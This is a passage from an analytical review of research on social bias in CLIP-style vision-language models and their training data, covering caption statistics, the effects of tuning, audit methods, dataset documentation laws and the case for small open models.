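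If so, developers can't assume that cleaner data is fairer. The evidence has weaknesses, however. Models trained on the filtered DataComp scored slightly lower than those trained on CommonPool, the pool it was filtered from (0.36 against 0.40). The 26 tests also include harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and the regression pools these with the tests of race, gender and age. The survey found that the flower association is stronger in more accurate models, so part of DFN's high score may come from that association rather than from social bias.

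Of the datasets in the survey, CC12M is the closest to being socially curated, because its builders replaced people's names with the word "person". Its low score gives Wolfe's argument some support, but the models trained on YFCC15M, a similarly small dataset without that replacement, did not score significantly higher. The low scores could instead be due to small datasets and weaker models.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) take a more favourable view of curation, having tested how easily irrelevant details mislead 194 models. In one test, models had to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object could suggest the wrong answer. On the worst-performing combination of car, background and object, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% accuracy, compared with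 54.1% for an uncurated dataset of similar size. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

Their other figures make that hard to accept. DFNDR-2B is filtered data supplemented with material generated by other models. DFN-2B, which lacks that material, averaged 62.8%, almost the same as LAION-2B's 62.2%. One curated dataset of 400 million pairs did worse than LAION-400M.

The two surveys also measure different kinds of bias. A model can become better at ignoring the scenery around a car while its associations with race or gender stay the same. Neither survey tests the effect of selecting pairs based on how they portray social groups.

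Both surveys rely on models that developers had already released, so a dataset is often paired with one company's training methods. For example, Google trained its SigLIP models on its own WebLI dataset and used a different training loss from CLIP's. Regression and matched comparisons help separate the effect of the data from that of the method, but they can't do so fully when the two nearly always appear together.

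### What the captions contain

None of these comparisons shows what in the data produces a bias, but *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* comes closer. The researchers used software to find almost 200 million people in the dataset's pictures and label their perceived gender and race. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women. In pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than expected from their overall share. People perceived as Black appeared 51% more often and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often, while people perceived as white appeared 22% less often. This directly supports the first step of Wolfe's argument, that web captions carry stereotypes.

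The researchers then compared the captions with the models. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they collected the captions containing it whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share of those pictures that showed women. They also measured whether CLIP models trained on LAION-400M placed the same word closer to pictures of women or of men.

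A straight-line fit from the caption counts explained 57% to 71% of the variation in one model's gender bias, depending on the photographs used to test it. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, the figures were 64% and 63%. The fit was weaker for a second word list with more general terms.

This is what one would expect from the contrastive objective, and it is the most specific evidence that the data matters. But it is still a correlation. The share of women pictured as nurses is probably similar in any large scrape of the web, so LAION's counts might predict the biases of a model trained on other data nearly as well. The Stable Diffusion result is a hint of this, because its developers used parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, yet the fit was about as good. A stronger test would be whether LAION's counts predict the biases of LAION-trained models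 better than those of WIT-trained ones.

The percentages also describe differences between words, not the overall level of bias, so a model that leaned towards men for every word could fit the line just as closely.

The labels are another possible weakness, since AI models produced them. Two people checked 648 images and never disagreed with the software about who was male or female, but the software sometimes guessed from clothing when a person was mostly hidden. Such guesses could build a stereotype into the counts. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white.

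The remaining 30% to 40% of the variation could come from indirect associations in the data, amplification during training, or measurement noise. The researchers note that testing how the training procedure affects how CLIP inherits bias would require training the model from scratch.

### How much does later training matter?

OpenAI's CLIP models did not go through the instruction tuning that chatbots receive, so that kind of training cannot explain the biases Wolfe and co-authors found in them. The FaceCLIP models in the 2024 study were OpenAI models trained further on 20 million LAION pictures of faces. Across the 34 attributes, their pattern of agreement with human raters correlated at 0.94 with that of OpenAI's models. The extra training seems to have left most of the original pattern in place, though OpenAI's models and those trained only on LAION already had similar patterns, with a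 correlation of 0.82.

Chatbots that can read images go through many more stages. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four of them on pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to tell. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four almost always answered neutrally. When told to guess the person's gender, all four chose "male" for most occupations. They called hairdressers male 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

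The researchers then compared the models' internal representations of each part of an image with male and female words at every layer of the network. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the association was female in the middle layers but collapsed near the end, while male associations persisted through the final layer.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues could compare versions of one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from before and after instruction tuning. The late collapse appeared in both versions but was milder before tuning. They conclude that pretraining creates the imbalance and later tuning amplifies it. This counts against the view that later training matters as much as pretraining, but it is a single comparison, and "pretraining" here covers the model's design and objective as well as its data.

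The researchers also doubt that the data's gender balance alone explains the male default, because the default extends to jobs that mostly women do. But employment figures are only a rough guide to what web pictures show, and a count like the one made for LAION-400M would be a better check.

The answer also depends on whether the concern is a model's internal associations or its output. In the Qwen comparison, most of the internal pattern existed before tuning. Later training has more influence on the output, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues credit it for the neutral descriptions. An image search or hiring tool that uses the model's internal representations directly is still exposed to the associations.

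## What did Wolfe and co-authors recommend, and did governance take it up?

In their CLIP papers, Wolfe and co-authors mostly measure bias. Their advice on what to do about it is brief, though it became firmer between 2022 and 2024. In later research, Wolfe also explores a different remedy, small open models that an organisation can run and adjust itself.

### What each paper asked for

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) looked at how CLIP labels faces of mixed ancestry. Hypodescent, also called the "one-drop rule", means assigning multiracial people to the minority group among their ancestors. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,000 series of faces for each combination of race and gender. Each series has 21 faces that change in 5% steps from an Asian, Black or Latino face to a white one.

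At the halfway point, CLIP matched 89.1% of the Asian-white women, 75.8% of the Latina-white women and 69.7% of the Black-white women more closely to the minority label than to "white". For men the figures were 47.2%, 45.2% and 53.8%, so the pattern is clear only for women. Halfway is a setting in the generator and may not look like an even mix to a person, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. In the Black-white series, faces that CLIP matched more closely to "Black" also tended to lie closer to unpleasant words. The researchers made only a mild recommendation, that what such models learn from captions deserves "additional attention". The 2022 study of American identity similarly warns that AI-generated content could strengthen the bias and suggests that researchers examine the public datasets.

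In a short passage on remedies in the 2023 objectification study, Wolfe and colleagues suggest documenting, curating and preprocessing datasets, as well as two kinds of correction after training. In adversarial debiasing, developers train a second network to predict, for example, a person's gender from the model's output, then adjust the model until the predictions fail. The other method builds in a prior assumption that words for social identity should not affect the result. The researchers say these methods "may" prove fruitful, but they didn't try either on CLIP.

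Wolfe and colleagues also wrote that policy "may be needed" to regulate how embedding spaces encode sexualised representations of minors, because people with no expertise can unintentionally produce such images from public models. This would go further than banning the images, since it would apply to a model's internal associations before anyone had made a picture. A regulator would need some way to decide when an embedding space breaks the rule, which they don't propose.

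The 2024 study of facial impressions makes the most direct recommendations. Wolfe and colleagues say that developers will need to curate CLIP models' training data significantly if they intend the models for general zero-shot use. They advise particular care with data when other people will use the model without further training, or will use it to train image generators. They also expect monitoring for subtle biases to become more pressing, because people may be less sceptical of a fluent, mostly debiased system than of one that is openly offensive.

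Developers can also switch a feature off. The 2024 paper opens with Be My Eyes, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the world to blind and low-vision people. The app temporarily stopped describing people because of concern about what the model might say about their faces. Wolfe (2025), in *Approaches to Epistemic Risk in Generative and General-Purpose AI*, a doctoral dissertation, treats this as a reasonable compromise, since the app remains useful for most other things. ("Epistemic risk" is Wolfe's term for the ways AI can damage the reliability of information, including through bias.)

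None of these four papers explicitly calls for audits before release. They supply a method for such audits, and the last step of the argument, that developers should examine models before general use, follows naturally from their findings. Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI came closer in 2021, when they called for study before deployment. In the dissertation, Wolfe writes that "partial evaluation" is insufficient for systems built on large web scrapes. One example is Galactica, a Meta model for writing scientific articles, which the company withdrew after 72 hours because it produced misinformation. Wolfe doesn't propose a rule based on this in that passage.

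The dissertation also suggests that curation is harder than the CLIP papers imply. Wolfe and colleagues studied how English and Nepali text models represent teenagers, and found that the English models linked them with violence, rebellion and sexual vulnerability. Wolfe argues that even accurate journalism can cause this, because what makes a story newsworthy also makes it a poor guide to ordinary life. Removing only toxic text would leave these stories in the training data.

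Wolfe also held workshops with teenagers in the United States and Nepal. The American participants mainly wanted AI to show how varied teenagers are, while most of the Nepali participants wanted it to show them positively. A curator can't fully satisfy both groups with one dataset, so "significant curation" involves deciding what a fair picture of a group is.

### What would a datasheet have revealed?

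For documentation, Wolfe and colleagues cite *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses it suits and who maintains it. They also say whether the data contains offensive material and whether it identifies groups such as women and men.

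A datasheet for WIT, OpenAI's private training set, would probably have shown how far OpenAI had filtered the data. Later researchers who compared models trained on WIT with models trained on LAION could also have listed known differences between the two datasets instead of guessing.

The gain would have been smaller for LAION, because its makers had already published much of this information, including how they gathered and filtered the image-text pairs. But their papers did not show which groups appeared unusually often with crime-related captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* revealed this only after a large labelling effort, four years after the dataset came out.

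A datasheet can only contain what somebody has measured. For 400 million automatically collected pairs, the honest answer to a question about stereotypes may be "we have not checked." Developers would still know from that answer to test the model, but not what to test for.

### Turning the experiments into an audit

The experiments can be turned into a procedure for testing a model before release. Suppose a company has built an image generator on CLIP and wants to know whether it sexualises women. Using the methods in these papers, an auditor could proceed as follows:

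1. Choose a specific harm and predict the result. Wolfe and co-authors usually start from a bias that psychologists have already found in people, which makes it harder to search through results for something alarming.
2. Find images that differ in one respect only. The objectification study used photographs of the same women in different clothing, and the hypodescent study used faces that changed in small steps.
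3. Write the texts, and try several versions. When Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan added "mixed race" as a possible label, CLIP on average preferred it to both "Black" and "white" for faces in the middle of the Black-white male series. An auditor who offered only two labels would have missed this.
4. Check that the test measures what it should. The same researchers ran their pleasantness test on 900 everyday pictures that people had already rated. The scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings.
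5. Test the encoder, then the finished application. An encoder test is quick and can point to problems, but the generator's own output should decide the matter, since the two can disagree, as they did for Stable Diffusion.
6. Decide in advance what result would stop the release.

The papers offer little help with the last step, because researchers can report a bias without saying how much is acceptable. Checking a generator against a limit also takes more images than one might expect. Wolfe and colleagues generated 100 per prompt. Suppose the company allows at most 5% of images from a neutral prompt about an 18-year-old woman to be sexualised, and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below this limit. If one image in 100 is sexualised, the upper bound on the true rate is about 4.7% and the generator passes. If two are, the bound is about 6.2% and it fails, although the observed rate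 is only 2%. With a larger sample, the result would depend less on a single image.

The classifier also undercounts. In the 2023 study, it flagged only about 60% as many images of 18-year-old women as the human raters did on average. If it missed a similar share of another generator's images, a true rate of 5% would be measured as about 3%. An auditor would need people to check a sample, as Wolfe and colleagues did, and then correct the count.

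Stable Diffusion returns a black square when its safety filter detects sexual content, and Wolfe and colleagues report these cases as well as the ones their own classifier caught. An audit might reasonably count a blocked image as a pass for a website that always runs the filter, but it should count the image as a failure for a model that people can download and run without the filter.

### What stands in the way?

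Nobody has agreed on a threshold, and it isn't obvious what kind to use. A generator that sexualised women and men equally often would pass a limit on the gap between them, while one that never sexualised men would pass a limit on the overall rate if it stayed just below that limit for women. An auditor probably needs both limits, and different applications could justify different numbers. A significance test can't replace them, because with enough images even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant.

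Outside auditors also need access. Wolfe and colleagues excluded OpenAI's DALL-E from their experiments because it included undisclosed bias corrections, and excluded OpenAI's GLIDE image generator because the company had removed its ability to draw people. In 2024 they studied facial impressions in CLIP partly because OpenAI had disabled facial analysis in GPT-4. Such restrictions may well protect users, but they also prevent outsiders from finding out what a model has learned. The company can still test the unrestricted version, so this is mainly an argument for giving auditors the same access.

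The law is a more serious problem when the people in the images are under 18. Wolfe and colleagues prompted the generators for ages 12 to 18 but looked only at images for age 18. They also withheld any code that could generate pornographic images of minors. For VQGAN-CLIP, the classifier's rate for girls fell sharply between ages 17 and 18, and they could not say for certain why without looking at the younger images. The drop may not be real, since the human raters' figures for age 18 were at least as high as the classifier's for 17.

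An audit that relied on software alone would miss the same things. Generating the images may be illegal even if nobody looks at them, so an auditor would need clear legal permission before repeating this experiment. Testing only prompts about adults would be safer, but it would miss the harm that Wolfe and colleagues thought might require policy.

### Who took up the work?

The clearest link to government is with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards. A NIST grant partly funded both the hypodescent and objectification studies. Wolfe's curriculum vitae also lists an August 2022 talk on bias in word embeddings and image-text models, given in NIST's colloquium series on AI measurement. NIST was evidently interested in the methods, but funding research does not mean adopting its recommendations, and the papers carry the usual note that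 their conclusions are not necessarily NIST's.

Wolfe lists three press articles from late 2022 and early 2023, in *MIT Technology Review*, *Insider* and *Business Insider*, that refer to the markedness study, which examined whom CLIP treats as a default "person". The list has none about the objectification study, which had the most alarming results. The *MIT Technology Review* article was about Lensa, a photo app that had undressed the article's author in AI-generated portraits, and Wolfe and colleagues in turn cite it as evidence of public outrage.

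Other researchers have used the work more heavily. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* and the retrieval study by Ghate and colleagues both cite several of the papers. These citations are not wholly independent endorsements, because Caliskan co-wrote the first study and Tessa Charlesworth, who co-wrote the second, had earlier published with Wolfe and Caliskan. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) cites the hypodescent and objectification studies.

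The literature review in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* covers several of Wolfe's papers but incorrectly describes the question-answering system in the study of American identity as using CLIP as its image encoder. That system was BLIP. This small mistake makes the evidence that CLIP passes on its biases look stronger than it is.

Lawmakers have adopted some forms of dataset documentation. Two laws passed in 2024 require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose models, and California's AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI, who must include the data's sources and whether they cleaned or altered it. These rules resemble part of what Wolfe and colleagues asked for in 2023, but dataset documentation was already a familiar idea, so the resemblance isn't evidence that lawmakers drew on their work.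 Neither law requires a count of how captions describe different groups, which would help most with social bias.

LAION did clean its largest dataset, LAION-5B, but for a different reason. It took the dataset offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. That is far too few among more than five billion pairs to change how the captions as a whole describe women or racial minorities, so the release does not test the curation that Wolfe and co-authors had in mind.

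### Wolfe's case for small open models

After the CLIP papers, Wolfe paid more attention to who controls a model. Wolfe's *Quantitative and Organizational Approaches to Epistemic Risk in Generative and General-Purpose AI* sums up the research as work on measurement, design and transparency. The transparency work is about whether scientists and public-interest organisations can avoid depending on companies that keep their models closed.

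In a 2024 study that forms a chapter of the dissertation, Wolfe and colleagues further trained small open language models, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, for specific tasks such as fact-checking. They made this affordable by storing the models' weights at lower precision and training only a small set of added parameters. After training on a few hundred examples, the adapted models matched or beat GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading closed model, on some of the tasks. Training and testing an open model also cost less than just testing GPT-4-Turbo.

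The results only partly favoured open models. The closed ones ran faster and remained better at identifying toxic text and answering questions about scientific papers. All of these models are now old, so the scores are of little use for choosing a model today. The argument for control holds up better, since an organisation with its own copy of a model can keep using the same version, repeat its tests and keep sensitive data in-house.

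Wolfe then interviewed 24 people at fact-checking organisations and found that many preferred open models in principle but mostly used closed ones. Some were uneasy about depending on OpenAI, and some worried about what would happen to their data. But for public chatbots, several trusted closed models more, partly because the companies had put more work into reducing bias. Wolfe concludes that organisations do best using both.

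Open models are also less transparent than the name suggests. Wolfe and co-authors could measure CLIP's biases because they had its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but without the training data they could not trace those biases to particular captions. A small open model released without its training data would be easy to audit, but its biases would be just as hard to explain.
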